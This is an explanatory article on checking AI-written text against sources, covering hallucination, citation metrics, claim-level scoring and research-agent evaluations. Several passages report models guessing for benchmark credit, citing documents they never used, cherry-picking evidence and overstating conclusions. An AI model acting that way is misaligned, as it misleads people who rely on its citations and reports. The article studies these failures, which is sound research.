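# Checking AI-Generated Text Against Evidence with Verification Steps and Debating Agents

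## Text that can be checked against its sources

In verifiable generation, a language model writes text with citations that let a reader check each statement. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text which words tend to follow which. Chatbots, AI search engines and automated research tools all use one to write. Their prose is fluent whether or not it is right, so readers need outside evidence, such as cited documents, to judge which sentences to trust. A system can also check its own draft, statement by statement, before anyone sees it, or have several AI agents (language models that each have a role and instructions) argue over the evidence for the statements.

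### Why fluent text can be false

Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation starts with facts that have no pattern. Spelling has rules, and a model picks them up from examples. Nothing about a person predicts their birthday, so if the date is missing from the training text, the model has only the general shape of an answer to go on. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound. Suppose someone uses the model's probabilities to sort valid statements from errors, in a test where half the statements are valid, and err_iiv is the share that come out in the wrong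 pile. Then the share of errors in what the model generates is at least

$$\text{err} \ge 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors (roughly 1 to 364 for a birthday), and δ measures miscalibration, which tends to be small after the first stage of training. For birthdays that never appeared in the training text, sorting valid statements from errors is close to random guessing, so err_iiv is near one half and nearly every date the model generates for them will be wrong. A related result concerns facts that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays do, a model that has completed only the first stage should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

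Later training could teach the model to write "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers compete on discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores better on average. They propose stating the penalty in the question, telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident because a mistake loses nine points.

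*PhantomBench* (2026) calls it well established that models fabricate more about a concept the less often it appears in training data. This is a problem for medicine and law, where specialist terms are common. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. It also reviews evidence that models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. Methods in which a model checks its own draft depend on something like these signals.

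### What a search adds, and what a citation leaves open

Models do much better when they can see the relevant fact. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested a dozen models in grid worlds, chess and computer-terminal tasks. The leading models made almost no mistakes about information they could observe directly, but still made mistakes when recalling information or predicting the consequences of actions. This result fits the reasoning behind retrieval-augmented generation, although a grid world is not a document. In this method, the system searches the web or a document collection before it writes and places the passages it finds in the model's prompt, so the model can copy a date, for example, instead of recalling it.

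This helps, but less than one might hope. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built conversations from 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and coding, and told the models to cite a source for each factual claim. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%, compared with about 60% without search. Fan and colleagues chose hard questions, and newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5, so 30% is not a good estimate for a current assistant answering everyday questions.

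One common kind of error in that benchmark is a claim that cites a real paper but misdescribes it. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a claim cites the paper introducing SimpleQA, a test made of short factual questions, and describes the questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but its questions must have answers that do not change over time, so a reader who confirmed only that the paper was real would have missed the error.

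When a model writes its own citations, it generates them just as it generates the rest of the text, and they can be wrong in the same ways. A citation shows the reader where to look, but someone, or some program, still has to compare the sentence with the source to find out whether the source supports the sentence. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) warned that citations make answers look more authoritative and could lead people to rely on them too much.

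### One sentence, two sources

An invented example will serve here and in later sections. A system has retrieved two documents, A and B, and drafts this sentence:

> The Great Barrier Reef was listed by UNESCO in 1983 [A] and has lost half its coral since 1995 [B].

Source A gives the year of listing as 1981. Source B reports the 50% loss.

The sentence contains two claims. A claim is one statement that a reader can judge supported or unsupported by itself, and here the listing date is one claim and the coral loss is the other. A source is a document that the system retrieved or received from the user, and may cite. A source supports a claim when a reader who accepts the source must accept the claim. By that test source B supports the coral claim and source A does not support the date. Linking a piece of generated text to the source text said to support it is called attribution. (The word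 has other uses. Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, separate tracing an output to outside documents from tracing it to training data, or to the particular model that wrote it. Only the first matters here.)

The draft is helpful in one respect, since each citation marker follows the half of the sentence it belongs to. If both markers came at the end, a reader would have to work out which document goes with which half. Cao and Wang (2024), in *Verifiable Generation with Subsentence-Level Fine-Grained Citations*, object to whole-sentence citations for this reason.

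Computer scientists had a name for the support relation before anyone applied it to citations. One text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, if anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. An entailment model is a classifier trained to recognise this. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, write it as a function φ(premise, hypothesis) that returns 1 for entailment and 0 otherwise. In the reef example a correct model would give

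φ(A, "The Great Barrier Reef was listed by UNESCO in 1983") = 0
φ(B, "The Great Barrier Reef has lost half its coral since 1995") = 1

A verifier is a model or program that takes a claim and some evidence and judges whether the evidence supports the claim. It may be an entailment model or a general language model with suitable instructions. Verifiers make mistakes. *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) compared an entailment model with human raters. The model's average scores for whole systems had a correlation of 0.96 with the human scores, but its agreement with the raters on individual answers was much lower and more variable. The model is therefore better suited to comparing two systems than to deciding whether to keep a particular sentence.

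A statement can be supported by its source and still be false. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, asked their system what drinking Red Bull gives you. It answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan from an article, and human raters marked the answer as supported. On a set of questions designed to provoke false answers, raters found 59% of the system's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. Similarly, if source A misprinted the date as 1983, the draft's date would be supported but false. Bohnet and colleagues deliberately accept this limit because judging whether a statement is factual is very hard for all but the simplest statements, whereas a reader who can see the source can decide how far to trust it.

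### From search to final text

Most systems that check generated text follow some version of one sequence. In the reef example it runs like this:

1. Retrieve. The system searches for documents on the reef and finds A and B.
2. Draft. The model writes the sentence above, with its two citations.
3. Split into claims. The system separates the date from the coral loss and puts the missing subject back into the second half, so that it reads "The Great Barrier Reef has lost half its coral since 1995" and makes sense alone.
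4. Check. The verifier compares each claim with its source. It rejects the date and passes the coral loss.
5. Revise or withhold. The system changes 1983 to 1981, which source A supports, or drops the first half of the sentence.

Step 3 becomes useful in the last step. A verifier that checked the whole sentence at once would correctly reject it, and a system that then deleted the sentence would lose a sound claim about coral along with the wrong date.

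Some systems draft first and search afterwards for something to cite. Bohnet and colleagues compared this approach with searching first, using short factual questions. Raters judged 65.5% of answers attributable to the cited passage for the best system that searched first, and 55.6% for the best that searched afterwards. Gao and colleagues found a wider gap with longer answers from ChatGPT. Citation recall, the share of statements that their cited sources fully support, was 73.6% when the model had the passages before writing and 26.7% when the system attached them later. Accuracy hardly differed (40.4% against 38.3%), so a model can evidently be about as accurate from memory while giving readers far less that they can check against the cited sources.

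Withholding weak answers also helps. Menick and colleagues let their system decline the questions on which its answers scored worst. When it declined a little under a third of short factual questions, the share of good answers among the rest rose from 80% to 90%, though users got no answer to the questions it declined.

Step 4 can use debating agents. In peer debate, several agents replace the single verifier. Each gives a verdict, reads the others' verdicts and revises its own, until they agree or vote. In judged debate, two agents argue opposite sides and a separate judge gives the verdict. Agents can also debate a verifier's verdict, with one defending it and another attacking it.

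The listing date leaves little to debate because 1981 and 1983 conflict. The coral claim is more open to dispute. A verifier that receives only source B will pass it, even if other surveys, which the draft never cites, found the coral growing back. An agent assigned to refute the claim has a reason to look for those surveys. Nakano and colleagues and Menick and colleagues both suggested debate as a remedy for this kind of cherry-picking, where a system cites real evidence that supports its claim but leaves out evidence against it. Menick and colleagues also suggested debate for claims that no short quotation can establish, such as the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher. In a debate, that claim would stand if the opponent failed to produce a counterexample. Neither team tested the idea.

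### Origins

WebGPT, which OpenAI published in December 2021, was an early system built around citing its sources. Nakano and colleagues trained GPT-3 to operate a text-only web browser with commands for searching, following links, scrolling and quoting extracts, which became references for the final answer. The references were mainly meant for the people rating the answers, who could compare a claim with an extract instead of researching it themselves. Raters preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

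In March 2022, Menick and colleagues at DeepMind followed with GopherCite, a system whose quotations were forced to match the source word for word. It could not invent the text of a quote, but its choice of quote could still mislead. Raters found 80% of its answers to short factual questions both plausible and supported, and 67% of its answers to questions that asked for an explanation. Each figure is based on fewer than 125 questions. At the end of 2022, Bohnet and colleagues at Google turned the problem into a standard task called attributed question answering, in which a system must answer a question and point to a passage that supports the answer.

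In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang audited Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat by hand for *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. The search engines' citations fully supported only 51.5% of their sentences, and answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. That May, Gao and colleagues released the first benchmark to score citations automatically. On questions that called for an explanation, even the best models left about half of their answers without complete support.

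In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (September 2023), Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues had a model write questions about its own draft, answer them without any outside source, and revise the draft. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) identifies the risk that a model with no external data may confirm its own mistake. For example, a model that wrote 1983 by mistake in its draft may well give the same year when asked about it.

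The field then grew quickly. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) found 134 relevant papers in a February 2025 search, including 28 from 2023 and 96 from 2024. Among the approaches that draw on outside documents, 58% retrieve them before writing, 18% search afterwards, 20% use documents supplied by the user, and 4% let the model decide when to search as it writes. Schreieder and colleagues also point out that ordinary retrieval-augmented generation does not provide attribution unless a developer adds the references. Most citations are coarse, with some 43% of the papers citing whole documents and 40% citing paragraphs, compared with 12% citing sentences. The researchers counted 300 different metrics but only two evaluation frameworks that more than one study had used, so scores from different papers can seldom be compared.

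## When a source supports a statement

### The "according to" test

A reader can check whether source A supports a sentence about the reef by putting "According to source A" in front of it and asking whether the result accurately reports what A contains. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) bases a formal definition on this question, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A system supplies a statement s together with P, one or more passages from a larger collection. The statement is attributable to P if an ordinary listener would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to P, s".

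The listener has to know what s means before answering. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out. "He was 25 years old" is a good reply, but nobody can check it against a document without knowing who "he" is and which moment the reply refers to. Rashkin and colleagues therefore apply the test to a version that makes sense without the conversation: "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". (Putting the missing subject back into the second half of the reef sentence served the same purpose.) A passage that gives Harrison's birth date, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968, supports this version even if it doesn't state his age, because the listener can work out the age from the two dates.

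It is less clear how much else the listener may add. Suppose a passage gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the listener has to know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures are for the cinema versions. People differ in what they know and will assume, so Rashkin and colleagues had five people judge each example and used the majority verdict. Before seeing the source, the judges had to say whether they understood the output, because they were less strict about vague wording when they could see the source.

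Under the instructions, an output also failed if it left out important context, used misleading wording or changed even a minor detail. One unsupported part was enough to fail the whole output.

### Full, partial and no support

A yes-or-no verdict loses information when a sentence contains several claims. Liu and colleagues used the same "according to" test in their audit of search engines, but also had annotators sort citations into three classes. A citation gives full support if the source backs the whole statement, partial support if it backs only part, and no support if it backs none. Partial support covers both sources that don't mention the rest of the statement and sources that contradict it.

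With the date corrected, the reef example reads "The Great Barrier Reef was listed by UNESCO in 1981 and has lost half its coral since 1995". Source A fully supports the first claim and source B fully supports the second, so each partially supports the sentence and together they fully support it. Liu and colleagues argue that a system deserves credit for combining sources like this. Their example is a sentence that lists better heart health and lower cholesterol as benefits of cycling and cites a different page for each.

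They also took the position that every statement about the outside world needs a citation, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. Only remarks about the system itself and questions to the user are exempt.

### Citation recall and precision

Researchers pair citation recall with citation precision, the share of citations that help support the statement they are attached to. An answer that cited every page on the internet after each sentence could have high recall, but its citations would be useless to a reader. Liu and colleagues defined both measures for human judges and found a precision of 74.5% across the four search engines. Gao and colleagues then wrote versions that a program can compute, for the ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation) benchmark.

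ALCE normally treats each sentence as one statement. Let R be the set of passages that a statement s cites, and let φ be the entailment model from the previous section, which returns 1 if the first text supports the second. Then

$$\text{recall}(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } R\neq\varnothing \text{ and } \phi(R,s)=1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where φ(R, s) means that the model reads all the cited passages joined together. The precision of a single citation r in R is

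$$\text{precision}(r)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \text{recall}(s)=0\\ 0 & \text{if } \phi(r,s)=0 \text{ and } \phi(R\setminus\{r\},s)=1\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The middle line describes a citation that is irrelevant because it cannot support the statement alone and the other citations support the statement without it. The program scores a whole answer by averaging recall over the answer's statements and precision over its citations.

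Suppose the corrected reef sentence cites A, B and a third document, C, about whale migration. The three documents together support the sentence, so its recall is 1. To measure precision, the program tests each citation alone and then the other two together.

| Citation | Supports the sentence alone? | Do the other two still support it? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (listing date) | No | No, the date is missing | 1 |
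| B (coral loss) | No | No, the coral loss is missing | 1 |
| C (whales) | No | Yes | 0 |

The precision is therefore 2/3. If the program tested each citation only by itself, A and B would fail along with C and the precision would be 0, even though the citations together fully support the sentence. Removing a citation and checking whether the rest still support the sentence tests whether that citation contributes to the support.

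The formula needs its first line because the removal test only makes sense if the documents jointly support the sentence. If the draft still had 1983, the three documents would not support it, even after one was removed, so without the first line all three citations would pass, including the one about whales. The first line gives all three a score of 0 instead. That is too low for B, which supports its half of the sentence. Scoring parts of sentences, the subject of the next section, avoids this problem.

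Gao and colleagues did not want to penalise writers for citing more than the minimum, because a second source can be reassuring, for instance on a medical question. The formula allows extra citations when each source supports the whole statement alone, but it can wrongly penalise them when sources support only part of it. If D, a second document that gives the 1981 listing, replaces the whale document, the formula treats A as irrelevant because D and B suffice, and D as irrelevant because A and B suffice. Only B scores 1, so precision is 1/3, lower than with the whale document. Liu and colleagues told their human judges to count partial citations whenever the set gives full support and no single citation does. Under that rule, A, B and D would all count. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the flaw and blame it on the lack of a model that could recognise partial support.

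ALCE's verdicts matched human ones for 85% of recall judgements and 78% of precision judgements, but the scores become less reliable when a system optimises for them. In one experiment, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question and the program kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, this raised the automatic score by 8.6 points but the human score by only 4.6, presumably because the entailment model had wrongly passed some of the chosen answers.

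### Support and truth

An answer can score almost perfectly on both measures while leaving out most of what the question asks for. When Gao and colleagues used the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer, with a citation to that result, recall and precision were both 98.7%. But the text contained only 18.9% of the short answers that the questions called for, less than half the share in ChatGPT's answers.

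Neither measure tests whether the sources are correct. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left source quality and the truth of statements to other measures. Source B can show how an outdated, disputed or selectively chosen source leads to a false or misleading claim.

Suppose first that B describes a survey from 2017 and that much of the coral has since grown back. "Has lost half its coral since 1995" is a statement about the present, but a reader who accepts everything in B is committed only to the state of the reef in 2017. Rashkin and colleagues interpret each statement relative to a stated time, so strictly speaking B no longer supports the claim, though it would support "had lost half its coral by 2017." A verifier that receives B's text without its date cannot detect the problem and will probably pass the original claim.

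Now suppose B is recent but disputed, and a second survey, E, found a loss of only a quarter. "According to B, the reef has lost half its coral" is correct, but it would be incorrect if it named E instead. If the draft cites only B, its recall is 1. If it cites both, the definition of support gives no useful answer, because nobody can accept both documents at once. The draft would do better to report the dispute by saying "One survey found a loss of half and another a loss of a quarter". B and E together fully support that statement, whichever survey is right.

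The third possibility is cherry-picking, where the system found both surveys and cited only B. Recall and precision can't detect this because both formulas use only the passages in R, so a document the system read but left out doesn't affect either score.

For these reasons, Schreieder and colleagues, in their survey of the field, recommend measuring correctness alongside attribution in every evaluation. This is expensive because, according to the survey, automatic measures capture only part of correctness, so researchers still mostly rely on human judges.

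### Whether the model used the source it cites

A model may also cite a document that supports its statement but played no part in producing it. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model will write "Berlin" from memory, and can then look through the retrieved documents for one to cite. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation. The paper defines a citation as correct if the document supports the statement, and as faithful if the model also retrieved the document and it had a causal effect on the statement. Citing a document that reads "The capital of Germany is Berlin" is therefore correct whether or not the model used it. If the model instead picks a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is incorrect as well as unfaithful.

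Systems that write the text first and search for sources afterwards produce unfaithful citations by design, because the text was not based on those sources. This need not matter to a reader who opens the document and finds that it supports the sentence. It matters more to a reader who takes the citation to mean that the answer came from the document rather than the model's memory. Wallat and colleagues are most concerned about law and medicine, where the documents are complex and checking them takes expertise.

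A faithful citation can look identical to a post-rationalised one, so researchers have to change the documents to tell them apart. If the model relied on a document, changing the relevant facts in it should change the answer or the evidence for it, while adding irrelevant material elsewhere should not change the citation.

Wallat and colleagues tested the second prediction on Command R+, a Cohere model trained to give answers with citations. The model answered real Google queries from five retrieved passages. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, typically a name such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and ran the question again. In runs where the phrase reappeared in the answer, the model cited the altered document for it 12% of the time when that document was a random one, 57% when it was a relevant document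 that the first answer had not cited, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

These rates would overstate the effect if the model sometimes cited those documents even without the planted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (September 2026) repeated the experiment with a control for this in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and required exactly one citation per sentence. They then copied four consecutive words from each cited sentence into another passage. In one case, the model had correctly written that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article on Ledger was still in its prompt.

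The main measure concerns retrieved passages that the first answer did not cite. On three question sets with Wikipedia passages, the citation moved to the planted words for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of sentences. On a fourth set, which used web text, it moved for 2.9%. The control rate is zero by construction, because deleting the planted words restores the original prompt. The model is set to give the same output for the same prompt, so it again does not cite the passage.

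The control makes a big difference for passages that the first answer had already cited for another sentence. Counting citations of such a passage anywhere in the new answer gives a rate of 79% to 90% with planting, but 100% without it, because Khan and Bhuyan chose passages that had already been cited. When they counted only the citation on the sentence in question, they found a real effect of 11% to 20%.

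The control rate is zero for that kind of passage, so it does not explain why their main rates are so far below the original 57%. The two experiments differ in model, prompt, length of the planted text and counting method, and nobody has measured the effect of each difference separately.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training for correct answers makes citations more faithful. Developers now train search agents by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which the model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to a final answer that matches a reference. The researchers tested three such agents built from the same Qwen model. The rates for two of them, Search-R1 and ReSearch, differed from the original model's by between −1.6 and +4.3 percentage points, with no statistically significant differences. The third, R-Search, was slightly worse on all four sets,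 and significantly so on the web text, by 3.0 points. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven points, so it rules out a big improvement but not a small one. The lack of a big improvement is unsurprising, because an agent that attaches the wrong citation to the right answer still receives the full reward. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding a penalty during training whenever a citation follows planted words.

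These results have several limitations. The agents had learned to run their own searches but here had to work from five fixed passages. The planted words always came at the end of a passage, where position alone might attract a citation. Khan and Bhuyan raise the possibility that a model citing a passage that contains its own words is following instructions, since the prompt told it to answer using only the passages. Four words are seldom enough to establish a claim, so most of the citations that moved would fail an ordinary support check. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models place citations partly by matching words than a measure of how many citations are correct but unused.

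### Lost qualifiers

The judges in the AIS experiments had to reject statements that left out important context, but it can be hard to tell which context is important. Suppose source B reports that half the coral had gone from the reefs it surveyed, most of them in shallow water. The statement "The Great Barrier Reef has lost half its coral" leaves out which reefs were surveyed. Readers would disagree about whether it is a fair summary or a different claim.

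The problem grows when a system draws one conclusion from many documents. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, October 2026) defines a smoothed claim as a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence that is supported by some of them but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. One report in the study concluded that building images out of discrete pieces, much as a language model builds text out of words, looked more promising than an approach centred on the image generator Stable Diffusion. The report cited the paper on Emu3, a model of the first kind. Human raters had preferred Emu3's images to those of a version of Stable Diffusion, but a table in the same paper gave Emu3 the lower score on an automatic test. A reader who followed the citation and found only the human ratings would think the conclusion was sound.

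To measure smoothing, Singha Roy and colleagues use a series of language model prompts called SmoothScore. The first prompt picks out a report's main conclusions, with any hedges the report gave them. Two agents then go through every document that the report cites, one collecting evidence for each conclusion and the other collecting evidence that limits or contradicts it. Further prompts sort the evidence by topic, so that findings on the same point sit side by side. Finally a judge, GPT-5, decides on the smallest repair that would make the conclusion faithful to the evidence:

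1. No repair.
2. Add a caveat, leaving the conclusion as it is.
3. Revise the scope, comparison or level of confidence, keeping the general direction.
4. Recast the conclusion as much narrower, or as mixed.
5. Replace it.

"The reef has lost half its coral" might score 2 if the survey covered nearly all of the reef and 3 if it covered a small part.

Singha Roy and colleagues scored seven systems on 125 research questions from four datasets. The table gives the results for the largest dataset, which has 65 questions about AI research.

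| System | Mean score | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 1.93 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 1.95 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 2.36 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST (open model) | 2.50 | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 2.52 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu (open model) | 2.57 | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93% | 35% |

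Outright replacement was rare. More often, a report stated a result from one setting as a general rule, or assumed that several techniques that had each worked separately would work together. Some reports also used words like "definitively proves" for findings that were only encouraging. Questions that asked which of two approaches was more promising seemed to encourage smoothing, since they push the system to choose one.

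The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions by hand without knowing which system had written them. They gave identical scores 58% of the time, and GPT-5, the judge, matched the first researcher about as often (56%). But of the conclusions that GPT-5 scored 3 or higher, that researcher scored only 62% at 3 or higher. Other models were much harsher judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Luna's conclusions in this sample an average of 2.88, compared with 1.71 from GPT-5 and 1.96 from the researcher. All of them ranked the three systems in the sample in the same order, with Luna best, then DR Tulu, then Gemini Deep Research. Like recall and precision, SmoothScore is also based only on the documents that a report cites.

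This seems to happen partly because the systems cite pages they have barely read. On the same 65 questions, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on extracts returned by the search tool, but qualifications usually come deeper in a document. Singha Roy and colleagues tried giving both models the full text of the documents they had cited, instructing them to match the strength of each claim to its evidence, and doing both. For Luna, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more was 29% with neither change, 23% with the documents alone, 26% with the instructions alone and 12% with both. For Sonnet 5, the corresponding figures were 61%, 51%, 44% and 25%.

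## Citing parts of sentences and parts of sources

The formulas in the previous section treat a whole sentence as the statement and a whole passage as the evidence, but either can be larger or smaller. A citation may cover a whole answer, a sentence or a few words of the generated text, and it may point to a whole document, a paragraph, a sentence or a phrase in the source. "Fine-grained citation" can refer to precision about the generated text or about the source, and a system can be precise about one and vague about the other. The reef draft has a marker after each half of the sentence, but a reader who opens source A still has to search for the date. GopherCite did the reverse, attaching short, exact quotations to a whole answer.

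How much of a sentence a citation covers and how much of the source it points to both affect how much a reader has to read. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated these amounts using news summaries for which people had marked the supporting source text. The table gives the averages in characters.

| Citation points to | Checking one fact | Checking a whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
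| Phrases in the source | 128 | 231 |
| Sentences in the source | 279 | 485 |
| Whole documents | 4,680 | 7,227 |

Narrowing the source text saves far more reading than narrowing the generated text. Citing phrases instead of whole documents cuts the reading by about 97%, while checking one fact instead of a whole generated sentence cuts it by 35% to 45%. Hirsch and colleagues give 54% for the second saving, but that figure compares 128 with 279, both of which are for a single fact. All these figures are based on the lengths of citations that people chose, and a system still has to find the right phrases.

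### Scoring the reef sentence claim by claim

Under the whole-sentence formulas, the faulty reef sentence scores 0 for both recall and precision, as a sentence with nothing right in it would. Scoring each claim against its own citation gives

$$\text{recall}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\phi(A,\text{listed in 1983})+\phi(B,\text{lost half its coral})\big)=\tfrac{1}{2}(0+1)=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

Precision is also 1/2. The zero now belongs to one claim and one source, which shows where the error is.

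Claim-level scoring also exposes misplaced markers. Suppose the draft has the right date but the two markers are swapped, so the marker for the coral survey follows the date. The whole-sentence formula pools the documents and gives a recall of 1. Scoring each claim separately gives a recall of 0, which better reflects the reader's experience, because the document cited for the date covers only coral.

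Citing each part of a sentence separately can also avoid the unfair penalty described in the previous section, where adding D, a second document with the 1981 date, reduced precision to 1/3. If A and D are cited after the date and B after the coral claim, each document supports its claim on its own, so all three citations count and precision is 1.

### Citations inside sentences: SCIFI

To score claims separately, a program must match each citation to its claim. Cao and Wang devised a way to do this for SCIFI, a dataset they built from Wikipedia. They first looked at 100,000 random articles and found that 85% had citations inside sentences, with higher rates among popular articles. They then took paragraphs with at least three citations, ranked them by citations per sentence and sampled 10,000 from the top quarter, using 9,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. For each paragraph, GPT-4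 wrote a question that the paragraph answers. In a paragraph about the US senator Richard Blumenthal, one sentence cites one source for his years in the Marine Corps Reserve and another for his rank of sergeant.

A model taking the test receives the question, the web pages that the paragraph cites and five other pages, in shuffled order. Its instructions are to cite after each completed fact, even in mid-sentence. Scoring has four steps:

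1. GPT-3.5 splits each generated sentence into facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-3.5 finds the shortest run of words in the sentence that expresses it.
3. A program pairs the fact with the citation nearest to those words. If two are equally near, it takes the one that follows, since writers usually cite a fact after stating it.
4. An entailment model compares the fact with each 256-token chunk of the cited page (a token is a word or part of a word), and the highest score counts.

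In the reef sentence, this procedure would pair the date with A and the coral loss with B. However, each fact gets only one citation, so a fact cannot get full credit if its evidence is split between two sources or two distant parts of a page.

The models date from 2023, when fitting the documents into the prompt was a serious problem. The version of GPT-4 that Cao and Wang used could take in about 8,000 tokens. They tried three ways around the limit, with these results for GPT-4, on a scale of 0 to 100:

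| What the model read | Support from citations | Coverage of the Wikipedia paragraph's facts |
|---|---|---|
| The opening of every page | 39.9 | 25.9 |
| A short summary of every page | 47.0 | 24.5 |
| All the summaries, then the text of pages it chose for each sentence | 58.6 | 21.6 |

Citations were better when the source text was fuller, though the last method also made the model choose its sources before writing each sentence, which may have helped by itself. That method also covered fewer of the facts. Larger models covered more facts but did not reliably cite better. When given the openings of the pages, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 17.9 for support, below the 7-billion version's 24.0. The small open model Mistral-7B scored 49.0, above GPT-4.

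The models seldom cited in mid-sentence, although they were instructed to. GPT-4 did so about once every four or five sentences. Cao and Wang therefore trained two open models further (fine-tuned them) on 4,000 of the SCIFI examples. Llama 2 13B then produced nearly 0.3 more mid-sentence citations per sentence, and Vicuna-7B nearly 0.6 more. Llama's support score rose by 14.2 points when it read openings and by 7.9 when it read summaries. Vicuna's rose by 1.5 points in one case and fell by 0.9 in the other. Coverage fell in all four tests. The training evidently taught the models where to put citation markers more reliably than which document to cite.

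No one seems to have published SCIFI scores for current models, many of which can read far longer documents, so these numbers are best treated as a record of how earlier models performed.

### Finding the claim by grammar: ALiiCE

*ALiiCE* (2024) uses grammar to find the text that each citation covers. It relies on a dependency tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on. In "Cups can be made of glass or plastic", for example, "plastic" depends on "glass", "glass" on "of", and "of" on "made".

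Suppose the sentence has one citation after "glass" and another after "plastic". The program removes the markers, builds the tree and ties each citation to the nearest word, preferring the word before it. To extract the claim for one citation, it finds the lowest point in the tree where that citation's word and the other citation's word meet. What happens next depends on which word is there:

- If it is the citation's own word, the program deletes the other citation's branch. For the citation after "glass", this leaves "Cups can be made of glass".
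- If it is the other citation's word, the program puts this citation's branch in its place. For the citation after "plastic", this gives "Cups can be made of plastic".
- If it is some third word, the order of the branches decides. For the earlier citation, the program deletes the later branch. For the later citation, it puts the later branch in place of the third word and everything below it.

The parser sometimes makes mistakes, such as leaving a stray "gas" in front of the next item in a list of signs of fetal death. To see whether such errors matter, the researchers had GPT-3.5 clean up all 5,858 extracted claims and ran the entailment model again. The result changed for only 37 claims.

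ALiiCE has three metrics. Two are the usual recall and precision, applied to the extracted claims. The third, the coefficient of variation of citation positions (CVCP), measures how widely the markers are spread within each sentence:

$$\text{CVCP}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}$$

Here n is the number of sentences, μ_k is the average position of the markers in sentence k and σ_k is the standard deviation of those positions. If words, markers and the full stop each count as one place, the reef sentence has 21 places, with markers in the 11th and 20th. The mean is 15.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the ratio σ_k/μ_k is 0.29. It would be 0 if both markers were at the end, or if there were a single marker in the middle. CVCP describes a writing habit, and a high value does not mean that the citations are right.

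In the 2024 results, Llama 3 8B had a CVCP of 0.44 on ambiguous factual questions when given five passages, compared with 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5. But its recall was only 64.8%, compared with 76.8% for GPT-4 and 78.4% for GPT-3.5.

If all the markers in a sentence come at the end, ALiiCE treats the whole sentence as one claim, much as the older method does. Markers usually did come at the end. When GPT-3.5 worked from summaries, only 8% of its answers to questions calling for an explanation had a citation inside a sentence. The two methods differ more on answers that do have citations inside sentences. For GPT-4's factual answers of this kind, ALiiCE gave lower recall than whole-sentence scoring (69.3% against 76.0%) but higher precision (75.7% against 66.1%). These differences match the reef examples, where separate scoring catches a citation in the wrong place and stops penalising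 a useful extra one.

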